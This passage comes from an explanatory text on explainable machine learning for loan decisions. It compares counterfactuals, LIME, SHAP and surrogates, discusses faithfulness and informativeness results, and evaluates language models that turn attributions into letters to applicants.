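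The counterfactuals alone did not establish that the grounds were illegitimate. According to a notice to banks from FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, the tribunal treated the four factors differently. It held that using sex in a credit decision is always prohibited and that using native language is particularly reprehensible, but that using age may sometimes be acceptable, mainly for young people. "If you were older, you would have got the loan" and "If you were a woman, you would have got the loan" have the same form, and a query could confirm either, but Finnish law treats them differently. The use of sex was prohibited even though the score reflected a real difference in default rates between men and women.

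The man learned the grounds through the ombudsman's investigation, not by querying the model or from a counterfactual that the company chose to send him. In a separate case, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the company to give a complainant information about the logic of its automated decisions, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice published by the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection authorities.

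A counterfactual that leaves sex or race unchanged is weak evidence that a lender treats people equally. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. Those for the three white students left race unchanged, so anyone who saw only those three would have had no sign that the same network's output depended on race. A lender could also delete sex from its records and use occupation instead, in a country where men and women mostly do different jobs. Changing an applicant's sex would then not change the decision, even if the lender still refused far more men than women. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering this kind of bias.

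## Faithfulness and information: what an explanation reveals about a model

One query to the model can confirm a counterfactual, but a list of weights or a surrogate model is harder to check because it describes the model's behavior on many records. Researchers usually check it by measuring how well it agrees with the model. Agreement is a sensible first test, but an explanation can agree perfectly with the model on the cases it covers without showing how the model would treat almost anyone else.

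### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausible if readers find it convincing. A letter giving the applicant's short employment history as the reason would be plausible but unfaithful to the loan model's decisions. LIME's explanation of the wolf classifier was faithful but implausible, because the classifier did classify animals by the snow behind them, even though that sounds absurd.

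In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reviewed how researchers in natural language processing evaluate explanations, and urged them to assess faithfulness separately from other criteria. They also argued for measuring faithfulness by degree, because a pass-or-fail standard may be unrealistically high.

Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but to measure its faithfulness they have to compare it with the model's outputs.

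### Scoring an explanation

With all eight loan records weighted equally, LIME's surrogate is 0.40L + 0.20M + 0.10T. It misses the model's score by exactly 0.10 on every record. A common measure of fit, R², compares the squared errors with the variation in the scores themselves:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average score) = 1 − 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.84

The surrogate reproduces 84% of the variation and, at the lender's cutoff of 0.45, matches the lender's decision on seven of the eight records. The exception is the refused applicant's record with the missed payment removed, which the lender approves and the surrogate refuses.

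The rate of agreement also depends on how the records are weighted. In the population used for the Shapley values, the record that the surrogate gets wrong describes a fifth of applicants, so agreement falls from 87.5% to 80%. A surrogate that approves everyone would have a higher rate, 90%, even though it would be wrong about every refusal.

Another kind of test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, which should change the output a lot. For the refused applicant, LIME with a narrow kernel ranks low income first, and removing it lowers her score by 0.60. SHAP with the population as its reference ranks the missed payment first, and removing that lowers her score by 0.40. Neither method made an error. LIME does better because the test measures the effect of removing a feature, which is what LIME estimates when its kernel is narrow.

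Ralinirina and colleagues used a removal test in their malnutrition study, and their results show how easily such a score can mislead. Their formula is

Fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with its top features replaced by averages)| / |f(x)|

Under the formula, a fidelity near 1 means that removing the features hardly changed the prediction, but the researchers read it as a sign of a noticeable change. On the neural network, removing the three features that LIME ranked highest, out of 83, gave a fidelity of 0.984, so the output changed by under 2% on average. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that LIME had found important features. Their combined Trust Score, which averages fidelity and stability, also puts LIME ahead of SHAP on that network. Most of that lead comes from the fidelity term, which should have counted against LIME.

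For XGBoost, fidelity stayed at about 0.62 whether the researchers removed three features or 82. They attribute this to the model's extreme confidence and conclude that the score cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones for this model. It is also possible that the first three features accounted for the entire effect.

### Does a surrogate have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are can't know whether to trust it in her own case.

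The two-question tree from earlier matches all eight of the lender's decisions. Rudin would reply that the lender should then use the tree. If the lender needs only a yes or a no, it would seem to lose nothing by doing so.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make the slightly more careful claim that the second model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This describes the outsider's situation better than "must be wrong", because she might have a perfect surrogate and no way to prove it.

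Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogates, because she defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. A counterfactual makes a claim about one changed record, and an anchor with a precision of 1 makes a claim about one group of records. Either claim can be entirely true without replacing the model, so the better complaint against these methods is that they leave too much out. Rudin also makes this complaint about saliency maps. In one of her examples, the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Both maps show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them.

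A surrogate can also match the model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case, the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could fit the predictions well without describing how COMPAS computes them.

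The same thing can happen in the version of the loan example where everyone in a certain neighbourhood has a low income and nobody outside it does. A surrogate could refuse residents of the neighbourhood who have missed a payment and match every decision about a real applicant, although the lender never looks at addresses. An auditor with query access could expose the error by submitting a record that no real applicant has, such as a resident with an adequate income, but a journalist with only a file of past decisions could not. Rudin suggests calling accounts of this kind "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations, which seems right for accounts built only from past decisions.

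### Learning from an approximation

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies, much as Páez does, that an explanation can give real understanding if its users know roughly where it is inaccurate and test its implications. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within stated limits. Oh also points out that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so refusing all approximations would rule out interpretable models too.

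The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes in which Klein and others trained models on images of pancreas tissue. Explanation methods indicated that the best model relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than on beta cells, which traditional accounts emphasise. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that the islets, the clusters that contain these cells, were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

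This is a good defence of post-hoc methods as a source of hypotheses. The researchers could check their ideas against the tissue, and they would have lost little if an explanation had misdescribed the model but led them to a true fact about diabetes. A refused applicant would lose more from a wrong description, because she is asking about the model's behaviour. Oh limits the defence to scientific work with accessible models and leaves ethical questions aside, so it doesn't cover her case.

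An interpretable lending model may be wrong about who will repay, but anyone who reads it can see exactly what it computes. A post-hoc explanation of a black-box model adds a second approximation, because it approximates a model whose predictions are already approximate.

A lender could still use explanations the way the diabetes researchers did. It could draw a hypothesis from an explanation, such as that missed payments predict default only among people with low incomes, and test it against its repayment records. If the records supported the hypothesis, they would help to justify the refusal.

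### One explanation, two models

So far the trouble has been explanations that disagree with the model somewhere. An explanation with no errors at all can have a different problem, which is that it says very little. Suppose a second lender uses an additive model, in which each risk factor adds a fixed amount whatever the other factors are:

Risk = 0.10 + 0.40L + 0.20M + 0.10T

This model also gives the applicant 0.80. Measured against an applicant with none of the three risk factors, her Shapley values are 0.40 for low income, 0.20 for the missed payment and 0.10 for time in the job, exactly as they are for the original lender. Both lenders could send her the same letter with the same numbers, and every number would be correct. But they treat applicants with a low income quite differently:

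| Missed payment | Under a year in job | Original model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.30, approve | 0.50, refuse |
| No | Yes | 0.40, approve | 0.60, refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.70, refuse | 0.70, refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80, refuse | 0.80, refuse |

The additive model refuses everyone with a low income, but the original refuses only those who have also missed a payment. A regulator might well accept only one of these policies. The difference also matters to the applicant, because disputing the missed payment could reverse a refusal by the original model but not one by the additive model.

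These two models have different shares when the reference is the population average: 0.20, 0.16 and 0.05 for the additive model, and 0.22, 0.24 and 0.05 for the original. But other pairs of models would have identical shares even against this reference. Once the applicant knows her own score, seven scores remain unknown, and the three shares give only three equations. With twenty yes/no features, there would be twenty equations and more than a million unknowns.

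A counterfactual separates the two models with one query, because removing the missed payment gives 0.40 in one and 0.60 in the other.

### When an explanation rules out possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this kind of example into a general definition. They begin with a set F of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. For a case x₀ and the actual model f, they define two smaller sets:

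- F_predict contains the models in F that give x₀ the same output as f does.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x₀.

Both loan models belong to F_explain when the explanation is the list of Shapley values measured against the applicant with no risk factors. If F_explain is the same as F_predict, the recipient has learned nothing from the explanation, and Günther and colleagues call it trivial. An extreme example is explaining a score of 0.80 by saying that the model returned 0.80, which is perfectly faithful but useless. An explanation that someone made up without looking at the model is also trivial.

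Ruling out a few odd models isn't worth much either, so they call an explanation informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of models can fit random noise. Draw n applicants at random and toss a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then search the set for the model whose outputs best match the coin tosses, and average the result over many repetitions. In symbols,

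R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is the coin toss for applicant xᵢ. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since a set may contain better and better models without a best one. A set that contains a single model scores zero, because one fixed model matches random coin tosses no better than chance. A set that can match any sequence of tosses scores high, and knowing that the model belongs to such a set tells the recipient nothing about how it treats those n people. An informative explanation makes at least some patterns of decisions about other people harder to fit.

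The results depend heavily on what the recipient already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the applicant's record | Any smooth function, or a straight line with tiny wiggles | A straight line, or a function whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
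| Anchor with precision below 1 | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | A decision tree of any depth |
| Some record with a different decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |
| The nearest record with a different decision | – | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

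LIME with a narrow kernel estimates something close to the model's slope at the applicant's record. If nothing limits how sharply the model can bend, it could have that slope at her record and still give any output for a record that differs only slightly.

SHAP's failure is more surprising because SHAP averages over the whole population. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for records that share at least one exact value with hers. If incomes are recorded to the penny and the other features are just as fine-grained, randomly drawn applicants almost never share a value with her. A deep tree can put each of those applicants in a separate tiny branch, assign any decision there, and adjust its outputs elsewhere so that the original applicant's SHAP values stay the same. The result holds even for sums of separate one-feature trees, although SHAP correctly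 recovers each feature's contribution to such sums.

If an anchor has a precision of 0.95, 5% of the people who meet its rule are exceptions. The anchor doesn't identify them, so if the model is flexible enough, they could be any finite group of those people. A precision of 1 would rule out exceptions, but an outsider usually estimates precision from a sample, and no sample can establish that there are none. Counterfactuals have a similar problem. An outsider who knew the nearest record that changes the decision would also know that every closer record gets the same decision as the applicant. In practice, the software finds a nearby record that may not be the nearest, so the outsider can't conclude this.

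A developer can make explanations informative again in two ways. One is to disclose that the model is simple or changes only gradually. The other is to promise that the explanation is locally stable, by stating a radius r and a rate δ such that the explanations of any two records within distance r of the applicant's record differ by at most δ times the distance between the two records. Slopes with this promise are informative for any smooth model whose slopes are limited. A few queries might show that the promise is false, but they can't show that it holds for every record within the radius, so an outsider who can't inspect the model has to trust the developer.

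"Informative" is a modest standard, so failing it counts against an explanation more than passing it counts in its favor. SHAP's explanation of the loan refusal passes when there are only eight possible records. Measured against the population, the shares add up to 0.51, so the average score must be 0.80 − 0.51 = 0.29, which rules out every model with a different average. The applicant still can't learn from it what would have happened without the missed payment. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation contains.

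They also anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to be about one decision. They answer that every practical method probes other records to compute its explanation, so it makes sense to judge the method by what its explanations reveal about those records. That seems right for LIME and SHAP, whose numbers mean little if they don't carry over to any other record. It is less convincing for counterfactuals. "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" may reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other people, but it answers the applicant's question. They also find it hard to imagine that current local methods are suitable for auditing, and this pessimism is more justified, because an auditor has to assess the whole model.

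### Predicting the effect of a small change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider whether someone who knows a feature's attribution can tell how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. They prove that with SHAP, or any other method that is complete and linear, she can't be sure of doing better than guessing unless she knows more about the model.

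A method is complete if it meets the efficiency condition, meaning that its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and the reference score. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Completeness can hide a feature's effect even in a model with only one feature. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone. Completeness then requires income's share to equal an applicant's score minus the average score. If her score is average, income's share is zero, even though the lender considers nothing else. It is zero whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

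The theorem treats the question as a test. Say an auditor wants to detect whether a model responds to small changes in some feature. Her sensitivity is the chance that she raises the alarm when the model does respond, and her specificity is the chance that she doesn't when it does not. Both refer to the model on which her test does worst. If she relies only on the attribution, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

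An auditor who ignores the model and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 on both. The proof shows that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant's record, some model has that attribution and that behaviour. To construct it, one fixes the model's behaviour near the record, then changes the model elsewhere until the average produces the required attribution. These models consist of a few linear pieces, so ordinary neural networks can represent them. The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover the loan model's three yes/no features.

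To test whether the problem is limited to contrived models, the researchers also looked at averages. In one very simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. For twenty cases per data set, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded each network's output. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but none of the methods worked well on the images.

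These results matter because people do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival, but a value near zero doesn't support that conclusion by itself.

Their remedy is to query the model directly. If the output can change only at a limited rate L, an effect of size ε has to extend over a stretch of values, and random queries within a distance δ will eventually land on it. With n queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

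1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an auditor who wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1% needs five queries for a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features changing together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the query count grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee depends on the limit L, and Günther and colleagues' positive results depend on similar limits, but imposing the same limit does not give SHAP a comparable guarantee.

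*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that lists of separate attributions can fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. Groups might help in the loan example, where an explanation could give 0.20 to low income, 0.10 to time in the job and 0.40 to the combination of low income and a missed payment. This explanation is barely longer than a list of Shapley values, and it distinguishes the original lender from the one with the additive model.

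Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude more broadly that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. This seems right, because an auditor can't try every record. But she can still detect an unfair model, as in the earlier case where changing only an applicant's recorded ethnicity reversed the refusal.

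### When methods disagree

LIME with a narrow kernel and SHAP with the population as its reference gave different main reasons for the applicant's refusal. Data scientists regularly run into such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often find that the methods disagree.

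Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared whether two explanations listed the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top k features that two explanations share. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. With k = 2, the two explanations of the loan refusal have a feature agreement of 1, because both list income and the missed payment, and a rank agreement of 0, because the order differs.

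The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan data, which had twenty features, than for the defendant data, which had seven. It was stronger still for news articles, where most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement also tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models.

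To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. The participants saw at least some disagreement in 96% of cases. When explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was one of the two options. Overall, in 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

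Favouring KernelSHAP is odd if the goal is to predict the effect of a small change, because SHAP did this poorly in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. But two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the loan example, both explanations are accurate but answer different questions, and someone who knew which question she was asking would have a sound reason to choose one. The participants had little basis for choosing, because they were asked which explanation they would rely on without being told what for.

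*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with a setting for how much agreement to aim for. If the training works by making the model simpler, it could help for the reasons Günther and colleagues give. On the additive loan model, for example, LIME returns the same slopes at every kernel width, and these match the Shapley values measured against an applicant with no risk factors.

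Agreement alone is poor evidence, though. On the original loan model, LIME with equal weights and SHAP with that same reference both return 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, so they agree perfectly on all six measures. Both would still mislead the refused applicant about the missed payment.

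## Fitting an explanation to its audience

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. "Missed payment +0.24, low income +0.22, under a year in job +0.05" is a correct set of Shapley values for the loan refusal. A data scientist could use them, but the applicant can't tell what the numbers are shares of, or whether any of these facts changed the outcome. Someone has to turn the numbers into an account she can use, and the method leaves open how to do that. Some of the choices involved drop true information, and others add claims that no query to the model has confirmed.

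### Recipients and their roles

In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett and colleagues argue that whether a system is interpretable depends on the role of the person asking. They distinguish creators, who build the system; operators, who enter data and read the output; executors, who make decisions using that output; decision-subjects, whom the decisions affect; data-subjects, whose records trained the system; and examiners, who audit it. One person can have several roles. A loan officer is an operator, and also an executor if she may overrule the score. An applicant who types her details into the lender's website is both an operator and a decision-subject.

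Machine-learning researchers focus much more on explanation methods than on the people who receive the explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and only 11% included a user study. The figures are approximate because the researchers used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched their own on 22 of the 25 they checked. The sample also excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

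They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen of them (44.1%) found it difficult to explain results to end users, and the same number didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Only four had run a user study. The sample is small, but the two problems are probably connected, because someone who can't tell whether an explanation is right will have trouble deciding what she can safely leave out when simplifying it.

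### From numbers to reasons

Miller reviewed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes rather than all of them. The person explaining fits the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

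The first step is to choose the contrast. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her, so her explanation should be about the decision and can leave out her time in the job. A loan officer may want to know why the model refused this applicant an hour after approving someone else with a low income and a new job. The missed payment alone answers that question. A contrast keeps an explanation short by removing everything the two cases share. But here the shared low income was also necessary for the refusal, since the missed payment would have made no difference to someone with an adequate income.

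Most models use too many factors to list in an explanation, so the writer has to select. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model with 17 inputs and passed only the top four factors for each applicant to a language model. Those four accounted for 72.3% of the total attribution on average, so the language model had no information about the remaining 27.7%.

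Percentages like this are a poor guide to what matters. In the loan example, the top two factors account for 90% of the total and the top one for 47%. The third factor, time in the job, never affects the decision, so leaving it out loses nothing. But an explanation without the second factor would not show that the refusal required both a low income and a missed payment. People also select causes in predictable ways, and Miller lists unusualness as one influence. Missed payments are rarer than low incomes among the lender's applicants, so someone naming only one cause would probably name the missed payment.

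Grouping related features makes an explanation easier to read, but it can change which reason comes first. If the lender combines low income and a short time in the job under "employment circumstances", the group's share is 0.27, more than the missed payment's 0.24. Every number is still correct, but the applicant now reads that her employment was the main problem.

Sometimes the grouping happens before the data reaches the model. Pratama and Tseng's model relied heavily on a loan grade, an internal rating that already reflected the applicant's history of default. The default record itself ranked 16th of the 17 inputs. Pratama and Tseng warn that a refusal notice that omits the default record could describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

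The next step is to translate factors into reasons, and writers usually add something when they do this. According to Miller, people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause, so a writer may write, "You missed a payment, which suggests that you are struggling with your bills." The second half is a claim about borrowers that may well be true, but no query to the lender's model could support it. It also makes an explanation of what changed the score sound like a justification for the refusal.

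Whether a feature appears to raise or lower a prediction can depend on the explanation method. When Rawal and colleagues explained one person's predicted diabetes risk, age lowered the risk according to their own method but raised it according to SHAP. A doctor's letter could therefore present the patient's age as reassuring or worrying, depending on the method.

Small differences in phrasing matter too. For example, changing "Your income is low" to "Your income is below average" adds a claim that may be false, because the model records only whether an income is low, which isn't enough to work out the average.

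Finally, readers have to be able to read the explanation. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined SHAP and LIME charts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are read from right to left. The attributions were correct throughout, but the standard software often reversed the words or broke joined letters apart. When text-recognition software read 200 labels in each language, it got between 82% and 98% of the characters wrong. A common workaround made the Urdu labels slightly worse. A 2026 update to the underlying plotting software fixed the default labels for Arabic and Persian.

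### Four accounts of the refusal

Suppose the lender has the SHAP values above, measured against its population of applicants. Its developer gets the raw output:

> Score 0.80, population average 0.29. Missed payment +0.24, low income +0.22, under a year in job +0.05.

An outside auditor has also run her own queries, and her file contains this:

> The lender refuses applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment, and approves everyone else. A short time in the job raises the score by 0.10 but never changes the decision.

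The loan officer sees a summary on her screen:

> High risk: 0.80, cutoff 0.45. Main factors: missed payment, low income.

The applicant gets a letter. The lender thinks it tactless to mention her income, so it gives the other two factors:

> We could not offer you a loan because you missed a payment in the past year and have spent less than a year in your job.

Comparing each account with the model gives these results:

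| Recipient | Are the statements true? | Does it include the interaction? | What might the reader conclude about a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, measured against the population | No | Removing the missed payment leaves 0.56, a refusal. In fact it leaves 0.40, an approval. |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | Changing either income or the missed payment reverses the decision, which is correct. |
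| Loan officer | Yes | No | Both factors have to change. In fact one is enough. |
| Applicant | The facts about her are, but her time in the job did not affect the decision | No | More time in the job would help. In fact she would score 0.70 and the lender would refuse her. |

Only the auditor's two-sentence account, which starts from a rule, includes the interaction. The others leave it out because they start from a list of separate shares, not because including it would take too much space.

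How much the omission matters depends on what the recipient can do about it. The developer can query the model again and discover her mistake in a few seconds. The loan officer may not be able to. If the applicant calls and says the missed payment was a bank error, the officer might reply that her low income would still rule out the loan. That would be wrong, and it could stop a correction that would have got the applicant her loan.

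The applicant's letter is the worst of the four. Besides waiting in vain, she might turn down a better-paid job to avoid resetting her time in the job. But if the new job raised her income enough, she would score 0.20 and get the loan, even with the missed payment and no time in the job.

### When tailoring becomes misleading

All four accounts leave something out, so omission alone doesn't make an account misleading. Checking that each sentence is true isn't enough to rule out a misleading account. The applicant's letter could be rewritten as "You missed a payment in the past year. You have spent less than a year in your job. We could not offer you a loan." All three sentences are true, but the letter would mislead her just as much.

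A better test is whether the recipient is likely to draw correct conclusions when she uses the explanation for her own purpose. The lender can list the conclusions an ordinary applicant would draw from the letter, such as "I should stay in my job", and check each one by querying the model. By this test, the letter can omit the formula, because she doesn't need it to decide what to do next, but it can't omit her income, because that could lead her to turn down the better-paid job.

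A lender can't foresee every conclusion readers will draw, and some will misunderstand any letter. But it could easily find the common misunderstandings by showing a draft to a few dozen people and asking what they would do next. An applicant would be badly advised by a letter that left out her income, even if the lender meant to be kind.

Comparing the explanations with one another is an even easier check. The auditor's file records that time in the job never changes a decision, but the letter lists it as a reason for one. If a lender would be uncomfortable showing its letters to the auditor, it should probably rewrite them.

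The letter to this applicant could instead be:

> We refused your application because your income is low and you missed a payment in the past year. Neither alone would have led to a refusal. If our record of the missed payment is wrong, please tell us, because we would then approve the loan. If it is right, you can apply again a year after the missed payment.

This version is longer but still uses no technical terms. Queries to the model support all of it except the date, which depends on the lender's rule of counting only payments missed in the past year. The advice holds whether or not she changes jobs, since every applicant without a missed payment scores 0.40 or less. The advice would fail if she missed another payment or the lender changed its model, and a careful lender would tell her so.

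### Language models as narrators

Few lenders could afford to have a person write such a letter for every applicant, and researchers have proposed using language models instead. The language model turns the output of a method such as SHAP into prose, but doesn't make the decision itself.

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the prediction, and a table of the person's features with their SHAP values. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences. In a survey of the general public, respondents found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time.

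Another survey tested whether 68 people understood explanations of credit decisions. When they had a story, 83.8% chose the best one-sentence summary of why someone got a poor or good credit assessment, compared with 33.8% when they had a SHAP chart. The stories also helped people predict the effect of changing two features, which 64.7% got right with a story and 48.5% with a chart. On a third question, which asked them to match a statement to the explanation, the difference was too small to be reliable.

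These are large gains in understanding the stories, but the surveys did not measure how often the stories were accurate. The loan story printed as an example describes the applicant as living in "their own house", but the table above it lists the housing as rented. Several of the surveyed data scientists also noticed that the stories contained assumptions, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

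*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) tried to automate the checking as well. The researchers used GPT-4o both to write narratives and to grade them, with separate instructions for each task. The grader's results matched human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives, and it flagged 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. But the researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 50 narratives, so it may do worse on new ones.

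They then produced and graded 2,197 narratives. With simple instructions and no examples of the desired style, the narratives scored 100% for accuracy. Adding one to five handwritten examples made them shorter and more natural, but accuracy fell to around 80%. Some of that fall was due to errors by the grader. In one data set, it failed every narrative, probably because the examples used words like "larger" and the grader had no information about what size was normal. In another, it marked a correct statement about poisonous mushrooms as wrong.

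### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured errors more directly. They took 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education, and had five language models write letters explaining them, based on the three features with the largest SHAP values in each case. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each letter so that the researchers could compare them with the SHAP table. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

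For 100 refused loan applications from a German data set, the percentages of correct statements were:

| Language model | Feature values | Direction of influence | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

These rates are per statement, and a letter normally covers three features. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate of 2% could therefore mean that as many as 6% of letters have the direction of at least one factor wrong. For GPT-4o mini, the proportion would be nearly 40% at a minimum. The more expensive models were more faithful, so better models may reduce the problem further.

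Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. Across all four data sets, 86% of the mistakes about direction presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the German data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini always described it as raising the risk, which is what most people would expect. A reader would have no reason to doubt such a statement, and a loan officer might not either.

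Some of the false reasons came from a poor selection of facts. In a third of the cases from a data set on secondary-school students, the three largest factors all pointed towards the student passing, although the decision was to assign remedial classes. The two Mistral models then presented some of these strengths as risks. One letter, to a student who had never failed a class, mentioned past "challenges". The cutoff in this hypothetical school was a predicted risk of only 10%, so the true explanation may often have been that the school was very cautious, which the list of top three factors would not have conveyed.

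These mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, having between one and five years' experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so only 37% of women were told correctly in their letters whether the most important factor counted for or against them, compared with 70% of men. Giving the language model less information about people's sex or age did not remove such errors, because the experience itself triggered them.

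Telling the language model an applicant's race caused a different problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added a disclaimer to law-school rejections, truthfully saying that gender and race had played no part, and did so more often for non-white applicants. The letters had a 250-word limit, so the disclaimers left less room to explain the decision. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when the language model was given their race and 28.0% when it wasn't.

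### Checking the prose

Pratama and Tseng audited one letter. Their credit model had given an applicant a 94% risk of default, mainly because the applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income. Phi-2, a small language model, wrote a fluent explanation that never mentioned the size of the loan. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a business, all of which had lowered the risk. One case can't establish how often this happens, and Phi-2 is far smaller than the models lenders can now use. But instructing it to stick to the factors supplied did not prevent these errors.

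They recommend three automatic checks on each letter before it is sent. Every factor in the letter must be among those supplied, each must have the right direction, and the most important one must appear. If the letter fails, the lender sends a standard template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that returns the errors to the language model for revision, using the original SHAP table to correct values, directions and ranks.

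Checks like these would catch most plausible falsehoods, and they take almost no effort. But the first letter to the loan applicant would pass all three. Both of its factors were in the SHAP output, both raised her score, and the missed payment had the largest share. The checks only compare the prose with the attributions, so they can't detect a problem in the attributions themselves.

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) goes further. Its audit requires that the stated contributions add up and that every number in the text can be traced to the calculation. It also compares the action recommended in the text with the action that would be supported by the original model or, in simulations, by the known truth. A similar check on the loan letter would compare the advice to "spend longer in your job" with the model's score of 0.70.

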